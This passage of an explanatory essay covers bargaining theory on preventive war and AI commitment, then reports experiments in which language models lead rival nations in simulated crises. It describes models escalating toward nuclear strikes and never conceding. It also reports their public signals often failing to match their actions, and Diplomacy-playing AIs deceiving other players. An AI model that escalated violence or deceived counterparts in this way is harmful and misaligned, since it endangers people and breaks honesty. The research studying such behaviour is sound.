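An American promise of restraint faces two problems, which Patell and Guest call the power shift and type shift problems. Penalties that seem large today may mean little to a country that has become overwhelmingly powerful, and the country's intentions may change along with its leaders or its power. Fearon's and Powell's models leave out the type shift problem because they hold each state's aims fixed.

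Making a large sacrifice now is a poor way to show good intentions. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to a restrained United States and 100 to an aggressive one that plans to exploit its advantage later. A sacrifice of 30 would be worthwhile only for the aggressive one. Public promises are also weak assurances, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to.

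A deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its promise might work better. But if exploiting its advantage were worth 80 more than restraint, a deposit of 50 would not be enough. The United States could instead build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to help attack other countries. Rivals would need to inspect the systems they know about and check for secret ones. Even a system that passed these checks might help invent a new weapon or build a less restrained successor.

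Patell and Guest think restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals are uncertain. For example, a rival might think there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use the advantage to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival values its independence at 100, this combined risk of 10% gives it an expected loss of 10 from waiting, so it has reason to attack if it expects to lose only 8 from a preventive war. Lowering the 40% chance to 30% reduces the expected loss from waiting to 7.5, which makes waiting better. Modest reassurance could therefore prevent an attack without removing all doubt.

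This reasoning assumes that the rival is already comparing these risks. Edelstein's account of why declining states wait suggests that governments may do little while the threat seems distant. The danger of an attack might then rise quickly once the advantage seems close.

### Agents that can bind themselves

Some of these problems would disappear if agents could make promises they were unable to break. The rising player in the two-day token game could then prevent an attack. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explores what might happen if AI systems had this ability. It was written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

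In DiGiovanni's model, two AIs first decide how to constrain their own future bargaining. They can make binding commitments, seek or avoid information about each other's commitments, or spend time preparing. Once each knows the exact program the other will follow, they make their demands. If the demands are incompatible, each carries out its fallback plan, which may be to fight.

A program can respond to the other side's program. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other side will give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Two AIs using this program could split the prize evenly. But if one AI uses it and the other has already committed to demanding 70%, their demands are incompatible and they may fight.

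The ability to make commitments can therefore prevent one kind of conflict and cause another. A declining AI might commit to a high demand while it is strong, and its rival might try to do the same first. An AI might also refuse to learn about its rival's commitments, to show that committing early won't influence it. DiGiovanni lets the ability to make commitments change over time, so an AI could expect its bargaining position to improve even if its chance of winning a fight stayed the same.

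In DiGiovanni's model, the AIs don't necessarily reach an equilibrium. Even if each has thought ahead carefully, they may misjudge each other and commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully believable and that only two agents interact, so reputation plays no explicit part. The model describes the agents' options but doesn't predict which ones they will choose.

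Two parties might also let a single machine act for both of them. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied how such a machine should treat its owners if they disagree about the world. He looked for efficient policies, meaning those that no alternative improves on for both owners according to their own beliefs. He found that the machine should give more weight over time to the interests of the owner whose beliefs better predict what it observes.

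For example, two countries ask a machine to divide 10 tokens next year. The first thinks the chance of drought is 80%, and the second thinks it is 20%. If the machine always divides the tokens equally, each gets 5. If it gives everything to the first country after a drought and everything to the second otherwise, each expects 8. Both therefore prefer the policy that depends on drought now, although one of them will get nothing.

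If the countries begin with equal weights and a drought occurs, the first country's weight should rise relative to the second's by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2. After three independent observations that favour the first country this strongly, the ratio of their weights is 64 to 1.

Both sides choose this power shift in advance. Neither expects to lose from it, because each expects its own weight to rise from 0.5 to 0.68 on average. Once the drought comes, however, the second country has a reason to reprogram or destroy the machine, so the agreement still has to be binding. Critch also assumes that the countries know each other's beliefs and continue to disagree. If they came to share beliefs, the weights would stay fixed.

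### Language models in simulated conflicts

These models of conflict describe what ideal agents should do. Researchers have also begun to study how language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, behave in conflicts. None of the experiments described here changed an agent's actual future power while holding its present power fixed, so none meets the test for planning set out at the start.

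Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini play 320 short games. In each period, every player chose whether to attack, and the first attack ended the game. Ranked from best to worst for a player, the outcomes were attacking alone, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked without attacking. Games could last at most 10 periods, but only some players knew this.

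| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know when the game will end | 65% |
| Two players who know there are 10 periods | 100% |
| Three players who don't know when the game will end | 81.3% |
| Two players who can exchange messages and don't know the end | 42.5% |

The first two versions are useful to compare because their present choices and payoffs are identical. Telling models about the end changed their behaviour, as backward induction predicts. But backward induction also implies an attack in the first period, and models that knew the end stayed peaceful for 1.7 periods on average. When they didn't know the end, nearly all the attacks came immediately. If the same 65% of games still began with an attack when players knew the end, the remaining games must have stayed peaceful for almost five periods on average. Some models may have recognised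 that cooperation would fail near the end without reasoning all the way back to the first period.

Relative power never changes in Chupilkin's game, but he suggests studying shifting power in later experiments. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) also studies messages, using models that represent nations in a game with no announced end. Each nation's instructions include a warning that messages aren't binding, but no description of a coming change in power.

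In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London came closer to testing how agents respond to the prospect of decline. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to strategic nuclear war. More aggressive actions usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

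Two of the seven scenarios described one state as rising and the other as declining, and swapped these roles while keeping each state's starting forces the same. In every game that used these scenarios, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance shifted. These arguments look like the preventive motive in Powell's model. One model playing a declining state wrote that it could not "afford to appear weak".

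But the instructions directly prompted both sides to act. They told the declining side that appearing weak would speed up its decline, and the rising side that this was its moment to challenge the established order. The games also had no version without an expected shift. The roles did not affect how the forces changed during the game, since only fighting reduced them. These games show that models can use the language of rising and declining powers, but not that they can work out for themselves what decline would mean.

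Behaviour changed more clearly in the games with deadlines. Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns, and in the other 12 the scenario set a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The table gives wins and losses against other models, and the average action on a scale where 0 is a return to the original positions, 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is strategic nuclear war.

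| Model | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when it had a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including threats to overthrow the government and warnings of an imminent nuclear attack, so the deadline may not be the only cause. The timing also suggests limited foresight. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A player reasoning back from the deadline would have expected a losing rival to take greater risks at the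 end.

No language model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. In the bargaining models, concessions are the main way to prevent a war when power is shifting. Payne suggests that the language models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation, or that their training made escalation easier to learn than giving way.

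Payne also reviews earlier work. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were more aggressive than national security experts. In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven countries make and break alliances, AI programs have negotiated well but shown a worrying tendency to deceive. Countries gain and lose power throughout Diplomacy, but these shifts result from the players' moves, so researchers can't use ordinary games to isolate the effect of expecting a shift. The best-known program, which Meta built in 2022, also combined a language model with a separate system for strategic reasoning, so its play doesn't show how far ahead the language model could plan.

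The bargaining games in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) vary how heavily each player discounts later payoffs (δ between 0.8 and 1) and whether the number of offers is limited. A more patient player can hold out for a larger share, but its patience stays the same throughout the game. The study concludes that alignment, the training that makes a model follow human preferences, moves models towards what theory prescribes and away from how people behave. If so, a language model that planned carefully for decline would be weak evidence that human leaders do.

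### What the models wrote and what they did

Payne's models assessed the situation in writing, forecast the rival's next move and then chose an action, so their reasoning was not a justification added afterwards, though it may still have had little influence on the choice. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often recognised that its position was getting worse and held back anyway. Its actions followed its reasoning much more closely when it could no longer wait. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

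The other models also failed to act on what they had noticed. Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, then threatened its rival's cities in the same turn. Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide a real strike but predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop at a threat. GPT-5.2 chose the last step before strategic nuclear war, and a simulated accident turned that choice into a full attack.

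Payne also compared the models' public signals with their actions, which matched in about 72% of cases for Claude, 75% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini. This measures how honest the models were with their rivals. A model that plans to deceive can have a low match rate and still follow its private reasoning perfectly.

In Chupilkin's experiment, the models gave their action and their private explanation in the same response, so the explanation may have been a justification of the action rather than the reasoning behind it. In games with a known end, they wrote explicit backward-induction arguments, yet some still waited before attacking. Language models were also trained on a great deal of text about the Cold War and game theory, so they can repeat an argument about declining powers without working it out.

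A better test could give a model the choice used earlier to define planning, an offer of 9 tokens on the first day of the two-day token game. In half of the games, the model's chance of winning would stay the same on the second day, and in the other half it would fall. Each game could start in a new conversation, so that the model could not learn from earlier rounds the way students can. The researcher could also present the game as a dispute between two companies over customers, so that the model would be less likely to recognise a textbook case of preventive war.
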